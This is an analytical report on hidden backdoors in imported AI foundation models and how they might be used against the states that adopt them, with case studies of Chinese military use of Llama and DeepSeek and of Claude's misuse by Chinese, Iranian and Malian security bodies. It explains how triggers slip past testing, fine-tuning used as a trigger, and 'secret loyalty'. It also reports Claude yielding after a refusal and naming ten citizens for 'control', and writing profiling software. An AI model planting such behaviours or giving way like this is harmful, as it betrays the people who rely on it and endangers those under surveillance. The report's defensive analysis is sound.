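# Backdoors in imported AI foundation models as a weapon against the states that adopt them

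## What is a model backdoor, and how could it reach a foreign state?

A model backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately builds into an AI model and that appears only under a condition its maker has chosen. Otherwise, the model works as advertised. Backdoors concern governments because many now build tools for policing, censorship, surveillance or war on foreign models. Researchers linked to the Chinese army, for example, have adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The supplier of such a model, the supplier's government, or an outsider who tampered with it along the way could in principle use a backdoor to sabotage another state's security apparatus from within. Whether that could work in practice depends on how companies make models, how the models reach the importer, and what the importer does with them.

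### Models, weights and training

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and that others then adapt to particular tasks. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the algorithm works through very large collections of text, images or sound and adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. The finished model is a file of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Nobody can read through these weights to see what the model will do, the way an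 engineer can read a conventional program line by line.

Few states can make such a file themselves, because developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on an index from the think tank Center for a New American Security, report that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. Most other countries take an existing model and fine-tune it.

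Fine-tuning is further training on the user's own material, such as a police force's past incident reports, and it changes the weights again. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the change as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W is a block of weights after fine-tuning and W_ref is the same block before it. The adapted model is therefore the original plus an adjustment. Khilar studies a case in which the starting model is trustworthy and the fine-tuning is suspect. An adopting state, by contrast, does the fine-tuning itself but cannot vouch for the original weights, W_ref.

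Distillation copies a model without needing its weights. A developer puts many questions to an existing model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains a new model (the student) to give similar ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and replicate the models' capabilities.

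### A rule with a hidden condition

In a hypothetical case, a police force uses an imported model to sort incoming reports into "urgent", "routine" and "no action". Before the police received the model, someone trained it to put any report containing the words "beside the old ropeworks" into "no action", whatever else the report says. The phrase is the trigger, and the payload is what the model does once triggered, in this case misfiling the report. Anyone who knows the phrase and can get it into a report can have that report filed under "no action".

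Microsoft, which published research on detecting backdoors in February 2026, describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do a particular thing when a trigger appears. The American standards agency NIST (2025) defines a backdoor attack more narrowly, for models that sort things into categories, as one that makes the model misclassify samples containing the trigger. The police model fits both definitions. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the idea goes back to 2013, when a researcher named Geigel hid a malicious payload in a network's weights. NIST dates the first backdoor by poisoning, which means planting a behaviour through chosen examples in the training data, to a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues. They put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, after which the model assigned any picture with the patch to the category they had picked.

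Researchers use two figures to describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it handles correctly. Suppose testers gave the police model 200 reports that deserved "urgent", each containing the phrase, and the model discarded 190. The attack success rate would be 95 per cent. If the model also sorted 92 per cent of ordinary reports correctly, and an untampered version did equally well, daily work would not reveal the tampering. Khilar's small test models behaved much like this. They answered questions about capital cities correctly about 88 per cent of the time, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But when the words "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, models with a working backdoor of this sort agreed with the user nearly every time.

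Routine testing is unlikely to find the phrase. If it turns up in one report in a million, a trial on 10,000 reports has about a one per cent chance of containing it. Guessing is even less likely to work. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length. The real odds are somewhat better, since partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, as Microsoft found, and in some models a single token of it is enough.

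A trigger can also be something other than a phrase. NIST describes an experiment in which sunglasses and earrings set off a backdoor in facial recognition systems. According to *You Are the Trigger*, other researchers have built triggers from fragments scattered through a conversation, and one group used fine-tuning itself as the trigger. In that case, an adopting state could test the model on arrival, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model.

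### What a backdoor is not

Public debate about foreign AI tends to lump backdoors together with other worries that need different remedies. Security engineers commonly divide their work into keeping secrets in (confidentiality), keeping the system free of tampering (integrity) and keeping it running (availability). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) places backdoors under integrity. Data flowing back to the supplier is a failure of confidentiality, and a supplier cutting off service is a failure of availability.

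**Data sent back to the supplier.** In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading through grey-market relay services for foreign AI models. Jiang (2026) reported the warning in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, though the headline also included the word "backdoors". Such a leak needs an outside connection. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data from a computer that has no such connection. The program code that comes with them poses a separate risk. Microsoft warns that an attacker can put malware into a model's files that runs as soon as the model is loaded. This is conventional software tampering, and conventional scanning is the first line of defence.

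**Cutting off access** to a foreign model can do great harm, but the victim notices at once and starts looking for a substitute, whereas the victim of a backdoor goes on trusting the model's output. On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the American company to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the worldwide shutdown to the company's inability to separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

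A backdoor differs from an ordinary flaw in intent, which a test of the model cannot measure. A model that misfiles reports in a regional dialect because its training data contained little of that dialect may do as much damage as one with a backdoor, but nobody chose the condition that causes the failure, and nobody is waiting to exploit it. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A state that finds a suspicious pattern in a model it has adopted may therefore be unable to tell whether someone planted it or it arose by accident.

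**A political slant** may well be deliberate, but anyone can find it by questioning the model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Banerjee and Aarne consider a slant the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions. Developers can retrain a model until it answers the Tiananmen question properly, but *Project Greenhouse* points out that this does not establish that hidden behaviours such as backdoors are gone. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged the models of the time incapable of this but thought that later ones might manage it in the near future.

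It is sometimes unclear whether a model has a backdoor. When testers told Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it was writing an application for a US defence contractor, its code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. This resembles a backdoor, with the mention of the contractor as the trigger and the hackable code as the payload, but unbalanced training data could produce the same result without anyone intending it. The effect is also much weaker than the near-certain effect of Khilar's laboratory backdoors, although an attacker might accept a weak effect to avoid detection.

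### Three routes into an adopting state

The most direct route is to download the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and a government can run the model on machines with no outside connection and, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts it, "no vendor in the loop". The supplier cannot change or recall the file after delivery, or see what the buyer does with it. A backdoor on this route therefore has to be complete on the day of release, and the supplier will not know if the buyer's fine-tuning happens to damage it. The supplier may publish a new version, but the buyer decides whether to install it. Everyone downloads the same file, including companies and agencies in the supplier's own country, so the trigger must be one that those users will not set off by accident.

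Developers can also redistribute downloaded weights under other names. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), and users were increasingly publishing adapted versions of existing models. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports research by the network company Cisco that found a country-of-origin label can obscure a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models it was derived from. A ministry may therefore run foreign weights while believing it has bought a domestic product.

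A hosted model stays on the supplier's servers, and the adopting state, under licence, sends it questions over a network and receives answers. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, countries that cannot train or host frontier models usually either run a more limited model at home or send their data abroad. After delivery, the supplier of a hosted model can still swap it for another, alter the instructions that accompany each question, give one customer worse answers than the rest, or end the service. Buying through a middleman does not protect against a cut-off, since firms that used the two Anthropic models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else. A supplier with this much control hardly needs a backdoor, because it can wait for a crisis and intervene then. The customer sees only the answers and has no weights to inspect.

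A backdoor might reach a state through distillation even if the foreign supplier never delivers a model. A domestic developer trains its own student model on the answers of a foreign teacher model, perhaps against the supplier's wishes, and the government then adopts the student. The supplier cannot alter or withdraw the student. It can influence the student only through the teacher's answers, which it could in theory doctor if it noticed the copying. How much of a teacher's hidden behaviour can pass through ordinary-looking answers is an experimental question. This route deserves attention because the student has a domestic maker and entirely new weights, so officials have less reason to suspect it.

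### The conditions for a working weapon

For a backdoor to serve as a weapon against the state that imported it, five things must all be true.

1. The state depends on the model. Someone must have put it into a system that does real work, in a version that carries the backdoor, and be unable to replace it quickly.
2. Someone has planted the behaviour. This could be the supplier, its government or a third party. Banerjee and Aarne, who write about threats to American systems, think states the likeliest to try, sometimes through recruits inside the company. The same reasoning holds with the countries reversed.
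3. The behaviour survives. The buyer will probably fine-tune the model and may inspect it, without necessarily looking for a backdoor.
4. The trigger reaches the model in use. In the police example somebody has to get the phrase into a report, and in a military system behind locked doors that may be the hardest step.
5. The effect matters. One lost report is a nuisance. If officers check the model's decisions by hand, even a thousand may do little harm.

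The chance of success is the product of five probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. Even if each probability were 70 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of success would be about 17 per cent.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A rare trigger is more likely to get through testing but is harder to deliver. Making the payload more drastic increases the damage, but the victim also notices it sooner. If the supplier hosts the model, survival and delivery are much less of a problem for the attacker because the supplier can intervene directly. However, a wary government has good reason to keep its most sensitive work off a foreign company's servers.

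## How far have China's army and police relied on Meta's Llama?

Chinese military and police researchers published experiments with Meta's Llama models in 2024, but outside investigators have not confirmed that any of the resulting tools entered regular service. Since early 2025, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has mostly asked its contractors for Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. If a backdoor in Llama could ever have harmed the Chinese state, it would most likely have done so through those earlier tools.

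### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a question-answering model for people who gather military intelligence from public sources such as news sites. Zhang, Li and colleagues described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), published in a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The team thought hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, made existing models unfit for this work, and wanted to reduce it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online, then compared the result with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that other developers had also made from Llama.

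ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, leading by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. If the scores run from 0 to 100, as is usual, these leads are modest. Each measure counts the words or word sequences that a model's answer shares with a reference answer, so an otherwise perfect sentence about a missile still scores well if it names the wrong country. ChatBIT also had the advantage of specialist military training. The comparison was unlikely to expose a backdoor in Llama, because both models might have inherited it.

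The political analyst Sunny Cheung, who was more impressed, retells two of the researchers' examples in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024). Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese metric for evaluating weapons. According to Cheung, the researchers considered the model ready for military question answering and operational support. But they had picked the examples themselves, and a model they considered ready was not necessarily in use. Pomfret and Pang, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of November 2024, could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities and found no statement from the researchers on whether anyone had put it into service. The researchers did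 say they would explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. That is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT could do much that Llama could not, but it also means that ChatBIT owed nearly all its ability to Meta's model.

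A common method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves that file intact. Cheung, citing the ChatBIT paper, describes LoRA as a crucial technique for customising Llama. The developer freezes the original weights, W_ref, and trains only a small correction, ΔW = BA, where B and A are two narrow matrices. A block of 5,120 by 5,120 weights has about 26 million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows deep, the correction has only 81,920 adjustable numbers, or 0.3 per cent as many. The model in use adds the correction to the original weights, which stay as the supplier delivered them. The correction may still change what the model does, including any hidden behaviour.

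Accounts of ChatBIT differ on which generation of Llama it used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 followed in July. The Japan Times copy of the Reuters story has "an earlier Llama 2 13B", while OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reproduces the text without the "2". Cheung also writes of Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first version. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the base model "LLaMA-13B", Meta's spelling for the first generation. ChatBIT therefore almost certainly came from the first Llama. To sabotage ChatBIT through a backdoor, Meta would have had to plant it in Llama by February 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper appeared.

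Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy bans military and espionage uses, among others, but Meta has few ways to enforce it because anyone can download the weights.

### Jamming, war games and police reports

Another Chinese team, at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 in military simulations. The team combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. According to Cheung, Llama chose the broad settings for jamming an enemy's radar, and the reinforcement-learning program adjusted them from moment to moment as the enemy manoeuvred. Scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent in one simulation, but the gain would carry over to real aircraft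 only if the simulator resembled real combat closely enough.

Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers train against. The model would interpret a complex battlefield and supply scripts for the units' behavior. Cheung says this work could improve training but does not indicate that soldiers had trained with it.

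The research on policing comes closest to a system in which a backdoor could affect ordinary people. Researchers studied the use of Llama for policing in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. The intended tasks included extracting information from reports, summarising incidents and classifying events, much like the tasks that the hypothetical police force with the "old ropeworks" trigger gave its model. Cheung describes such models as "deployed" in a section heading, but says in the text below it that implementation was still under study. Pomfret and Pang mention a June 2024 paper on using Llama to process large amounts of police data and support decisions. Neither account identifies a police force that depended on Llama.

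*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found that the National University of Defense Technology had applied in October 2024 to patent a system for processing satellite images. The application refers repeatedly to two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. In December, an institute of the Academy of Military Sciences applied to patent a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English websites. The application's first named inventor, Geng Guotong, had also co-written the ChatBIT paper. Llama was one of several candidate base models, alongside Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. A NORINCO institute had already chosen a Chinese base model, ChatGLM, for the military intelligence model it described in an October application. Chinese defence researchers were therefore using alternatives to Llama even before DeepSeek became popular.

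Haver also describes DataExa, a company that advertises a "military large model" and lists PLA theatre commands among its customers. DataExa said in 2023 that it had developed the product on a platform that included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project. These claims suggest deployment more directly than an academic paper does, but it is unclear whether customers received any Llama weights, and a company video showed ChatGLM running the product's intelligence chatbot. Haver warns that firms selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

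### A tool for watching protests abroad

In February 2025 OpenAI reported a surveillance tool that may have been further along. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) explains why the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. Their operators were using ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The tool was meant to collect posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the findings to the Chinese authorities.

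One account used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to this tool. The most frequently named model in the code was llama3.1:8b, a Llama model with eight billion weights. The code ran it through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. OpenAI discovered the project only because the operators used a hosted model for programming help.

The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. If those claims were true, a Llama-based tool may already have been serving the Chinese state. But OpenAI could not verify the descriptions, which read like advertising, and could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code. It also did not identify the operators' employer. This is good evidence that someone was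 building a surveillance product on Llama, but much weaker evidence that a government agency relied on it.

### The turn to DeepSeek

The PLA quickly took up DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, and its R1 model, released in January 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, the earliest from February. Some of these refer to the same document, so there were fewer separate purchases. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and just one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents over six months. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, and at that rate would post more than four million in six months.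 We can therefore learn from the notices which model buyers preferred when they named one, but very little about how much of the army uses AI.

DeepSeek appealed partly because, according to PLA researchers, it needs less computing power and so can run on less advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's. China also had a political motive, which its officials call "algorithmic sovereignty" and Reuters describes as reducing dependence on Western technology while strengthening control over critical digital infrastructure. According to Haver, researchers at the People's Public Security University had already warned in June 2024 that ChatGPT could carry Western values into intelligence work. They were worried about political slant rather than backdoors, but a domestic model would ease both concerns.

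One PLA unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison, and another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles (McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, April 2026). Most of this work is probably still experimental. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found that most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The collection leaves out classified documents, and the requests are no longer online for others to check. A public request is also evidence only that a unit wanted a system, not that anyone built it, delivered it or persuaded soldiers to use it.

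The police have moved in the same direction, though more slowly. Cheung and Lau describe pilots in which police use DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the street, and efforts to add it to video surveillance. They say that most applications are still pilots and that police use the model mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. They cite a 2024 book for this, which is older than the DeepSeek models that became popular in 2025, so the judgement seems to be their own. It is still plausible, since they also describe local police work as extremely labour-intensive.

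Choosing a Chinese supplier has not ended worries about sabotage. Cheung and Lau, citing a paper from the National University of Defense Technology, report fears that the open-source parts of DeepSeek's ecosystem could expose code, leak data or allow adversaries to manipulate the system. Supporters of DeepSeek propose "federated verification", watermark tracing and multifactor authentication as safeguards. Authentication controls who can log in and a watermark helps trace where something came from, but neither would reveal a behaviour already present in the weights. Verification might reveal one, depending on what the inspectors looked for.

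Evaluators have also found that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Nobody has suggested that this is sabotage, but users could mistake a backdoor that caused similar behavior for this known fault.

### The position in late 2026

China's military still favours Chinese models in its most recent procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee helped produce in November, describes a PLA notice from January 2026 for servers for a command system that would support both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May the military invited comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax entirely on an internal network with no internet access. In a July notice, it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

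Another notice that month specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where personnel practise attacks. It called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", terms that McFaul and Bresnick also found in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province. The two notices may belong to a single project, which is another reason not to count each notice as a separate system. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

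The PLA also seems reluctant to trust outside models with secrets. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) cites a paper in which members of a PLA intelligence unit called third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They instead trained a domestic model on summaries that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written.

It is unknown whether ChatBIT, the Yueqing system or the protest-monitoring tool is running today. Llama does not appear in any of the 2026 notices that IANS describes, but the committees were investigating Chinese models and had little reason to look for American ones. A research group could also have kept an old Llama-based tool without advertising for a new one.

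The PLA may also use Llama under another name. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. The only model of that size that DeepSeek had published by then was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it was planning to use a version of Llama for military research.

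## Which other governments run surveillance or policing on imported models?

Security offices in China and Iran used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, for surveillance in 2026. Mali's intelligence service has a phone-monitoring system that uses a language model of undisclosed origin. Evidence about other governments is weaker. Russian businesses use Chinese models heavily, but this does not show that the Russian police do. A Chinese camera maker sells video recorders with built-in AI models but does not name the states that buy them.

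An agency can use an imported model in an enforcement system in two ways. It can run the model inside the system to read posts or write files on suspects, in which case a backdoor could make the model misjudge people directly. Or programmers can use the model only to write the system's code. A backdoor could then act only through flaws in that code, but the flaws would remain even after the agency lost access to the model.

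### Claude in Chinese and Iranian security offices

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes surveillance operations that the company shut down between January and July. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, so staff at the Chinese and Iranian offices had to get around its restrictions.

In China, a group that Anthropic believes was a city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to monitor public opinion online. The group's system extracted posts, queried a government surveillance database and sent supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Someone linked to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named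 ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for coercive talks or watching their movements. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so the rest of the bureau could do the same.

Other Chinese users compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese Presbyterians, looking for scandals and other leverage. One automated system scored 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity. Another user, who knew no Arabic, had Claude write messages in Syrian dialect to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters. Anthropic has medium confidence that a government contractor ran the news system, and low confidence that a contractor ran the Syrian operation for state security.

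Anthropic is more confident about Iran. It banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units supplied data to "Arman", a case-management system. Each person's file in Arman held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It also claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though Anthropic does not say how many of those profiles involved Claude.

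The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude mainly to write code. Its best-known product, a Firefox browser extension disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling but often agreed to write the software that made profiling possible. A separate Iranian account used Claude to design parts of a mass-surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Programs like these can keep running after a ban because they do not need Claude to work.

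Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic did not need a backdoor to examine suspicious accounts, close them, or see the secrets that security officers entered. An officer who pasted a watch list into Claude was giving it to an American company, and Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate.

Surveillance may have continued after the bans. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models. Anthropic also reports that a Chinese religious affairs unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office with an AI assistant. An office like that would struggle to work without a model, but it could probably replace Claude with another one.

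Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot check its records. It has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works, although it admits that its safeguards failed in several of these cases. Axios adds an interview with Klein but no independent confirmation. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such use is. They also show little about the use of open-weight models, which no supplier can monitor.

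### Mali's phone-monitoring system

Mali's state intelligence service is the clearest example of an agency that kept its system after losing access to Claude. According to Anthropic, one subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build the system, called "Lakana 360". It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and its features include recognising a speaker who switches SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption and inferring secret meetings.

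One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the component does not require one by default.

The consultant used Claude to program the platform, but Claude did not write the dossiers. The finished platform runs on the agency's premises with a local model that Anthropic does not name. Banning the consultant stopped further design work with Claude but did not affect the deployed system.

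Mali's intelligence service could therefore be exposed to two suppliers. Claude might have put flaws into the code, although nobody has reported any. The local model could misrepresent someone in a dossier if it contained a backdoor. That model is probably foreign, because developing one from scratch is expensive. But outsiders don't know its name, so they cannot trace its lineage or say which government might have had a chance to tamper with it.

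### Iran's interest in models it can run itself

Iran has strong reasons to prefer open-weight models. Sanctions make American services hard to obtain, and suppliers close Iranian accounts when they find them. The state also cuts the country off from the internet during crises, which can leave officials unable to reach a model hosted abroad. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes a blackout that began on 8 January 2026 and lasted 88 days.

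In 2025, Iran began testing a national AI platform that would keep working without the global internet. Sharif University in Tehran, which has close military ties, developed it. Israeli and US air strikes severely damaged the platform's main data centre in early April 2026. Analysts quoted in the Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* say that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure from open-source and locally designed models on closed networks. The article does not identify the models or say that the police used them.

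The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* (November 2026) treats the known misuse of Claude as a clue to what Iran may be doing with open-weight models, where no supplier can see it. The inference is reasonable, but the Claude cases cannot confirm it. A security executive similarly predicted in Fortune (2026) that Iran would favour local models with "no kill switch" and no logging, but she was talking about hacking groups, whose needs differ from those of a police force with a national database.

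There is better evidence for the use of an older kind of imported AI, facial recognition. Recorded Future cites an investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which found from leaked corporate records that Iran's surveillance apparatus had used the Russian system FindFace since August 2019. A company headed by a member of the Revolutionary Guards later distributed licences for it, including to firms that supplied software to the Guards and the intelligence ministry. FindFace can also map a person's relationships from the people they meet. Recorded Future thinks the authorities very likely used it during the crackdown on protests in January 2026, although the investigation did not verify this directly.

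FindFace is a facial recognition system rather than a language model, but such systems can also carry backdoors, as the experiment with sunglasses showed. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with FindFace. Iran's use of it shows that sanctions and official talk of self-reliance have not kept foreign AI out of the country's security system.

### Chinese models in Russia

Russian companies have adopted Chinese models openly. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its T-lite and T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and moved to Qwen 3 for T-Pro 2.0, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The bank says building on an existing model costs up to 90 per cent less than training one from scratch. It trained the Qwen models further on Russian web pages, books and code, which usually changes a model far more than the small LoRA corrections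 the ChatBIT researchers used. The Russia Program says some models from Yandex and Sber, two of Russia's biggest technology developers, are also "reportedly" based on Chinese models.

Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen handled 21.2 per cent of the tokens processed on Yandex's cloud platform for businesses in the first half of 2026 and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, a combined 34.7 per cent. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS accounted for 7.5 per cent and Yandex's own models for 54 per cent. If all of those Yandex models were derived from Chinese models, which nobody has shown, the share with Chinese origins would rise to almost 89 per cent. The platform's head said use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold since 2025.

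The customers in these figures are businesses, so the figures don't show whether Russian police or security services use Chinese models such as Qwen. They do show that Russian engineers know these models well and can get them easily, so an agency that wanted a language model would have ready access to Chinese ones. Neither Meduza nor The Russia Program identifies a police force or security service that has adopted one.

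The Russian state uses foreign AI software for office work. In *Russia's State AI Assistant Is Reportedly Powered by US Developers' Code*, Khomenko recounts a report by the Russian outlet CNews that the digital ministry added an "AI Assistant for Officials" to its registry of domestic software, even though the assistant relies on two American open-source projects. One is Ollama, which also appeared in the code of the Chinese protest-monitoring tool. The other is ChromaDB, a database that helps a model find stored documents. For years the registry's rules placed no limit on foreign open-source code, and Russia has only recently begun to close this loophole.

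The assistant can work on isolated government networks, where it writes up meetings, makes task lists and removes inappropriate language from reports. According to its documentation, it makes no management decisions. Khomenko does not say which model Ollama runs here. The case shows that foreign code has entered Russian government offices, but not that foreign weights have, or that either is used in policing.

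### Surveillance products with a model inside

A police force can also import a model without choosing it, by buying equipment that contains it. In June 2025 the Chinese camera maker Hikvision (2025) announced AcuSeek, a video recorder that uses the company's Guanlan models to search footage from a written description. A sales listing on the trade site HKTDC gives the example "Person approaching a white SUV" and says the product supports more than 30 languages, so Hikvision evidently hopes to sell it abroad.

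For an attacker, one advantage of such a recorder over a downloaded model is that the buyer will probably use the installed model without fine-tuning it and may have no practical way to examine its weights.

Police in China already use this type of technology. According to The Decoder, local authorities are adding vision and language models from Hikvision and Huawei to millions of old cameras. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* reports that 155 countries receive Hikvision's surveillance technology and that police departments are among the places with its cameras, but most of that equipment may contain no language model. Neither Hikvision's announcement nor the sales listing names a foreign police force that has bought AcuSeek, though such sales could easily go unannounced.

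China is also spreading software for monitoring public opinion in minority languages across countries in its Belt and Road investment programme, according to an interview published by Inter Press Service. This software may be more directly tied to censorship than cameras are, but the interview does not establish which agencies run it or whether it contains a foundation model.

Some sellers are based outside China. In June 2026, Anthropic also banned an account that it linked to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. S2T was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, political leaning and social group, and to write briefings in the style of an Arab government report. Its customers were probably in the Gulf, and the product was still at the pilot stage when the account was closed. A ministry that bought such a product might never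 learn whose model was doing the sorting.

### How strong is each case?

In the table below, "confirmed" means a supplier's investigation or leaked records document security bodies using an imported model in enforcement work. "Likely" means an important link, such as the model's foreign origin, is inferred. "Only possible" means an agency could have such a model, but nobody has documented its use in enforcement.

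| Case | Imported model | Enforcement use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese police and state security offices | Claude, hosted | Confirmed by Anthropic alone, until the bans |
| Iranian security units | Claude, hosted | Confirmed by Anthropic alone, until the bans |
| Iranian facial recognition | FindFace, not a language model | Confirmed by leaked records; use against the 2026 protests very likely |
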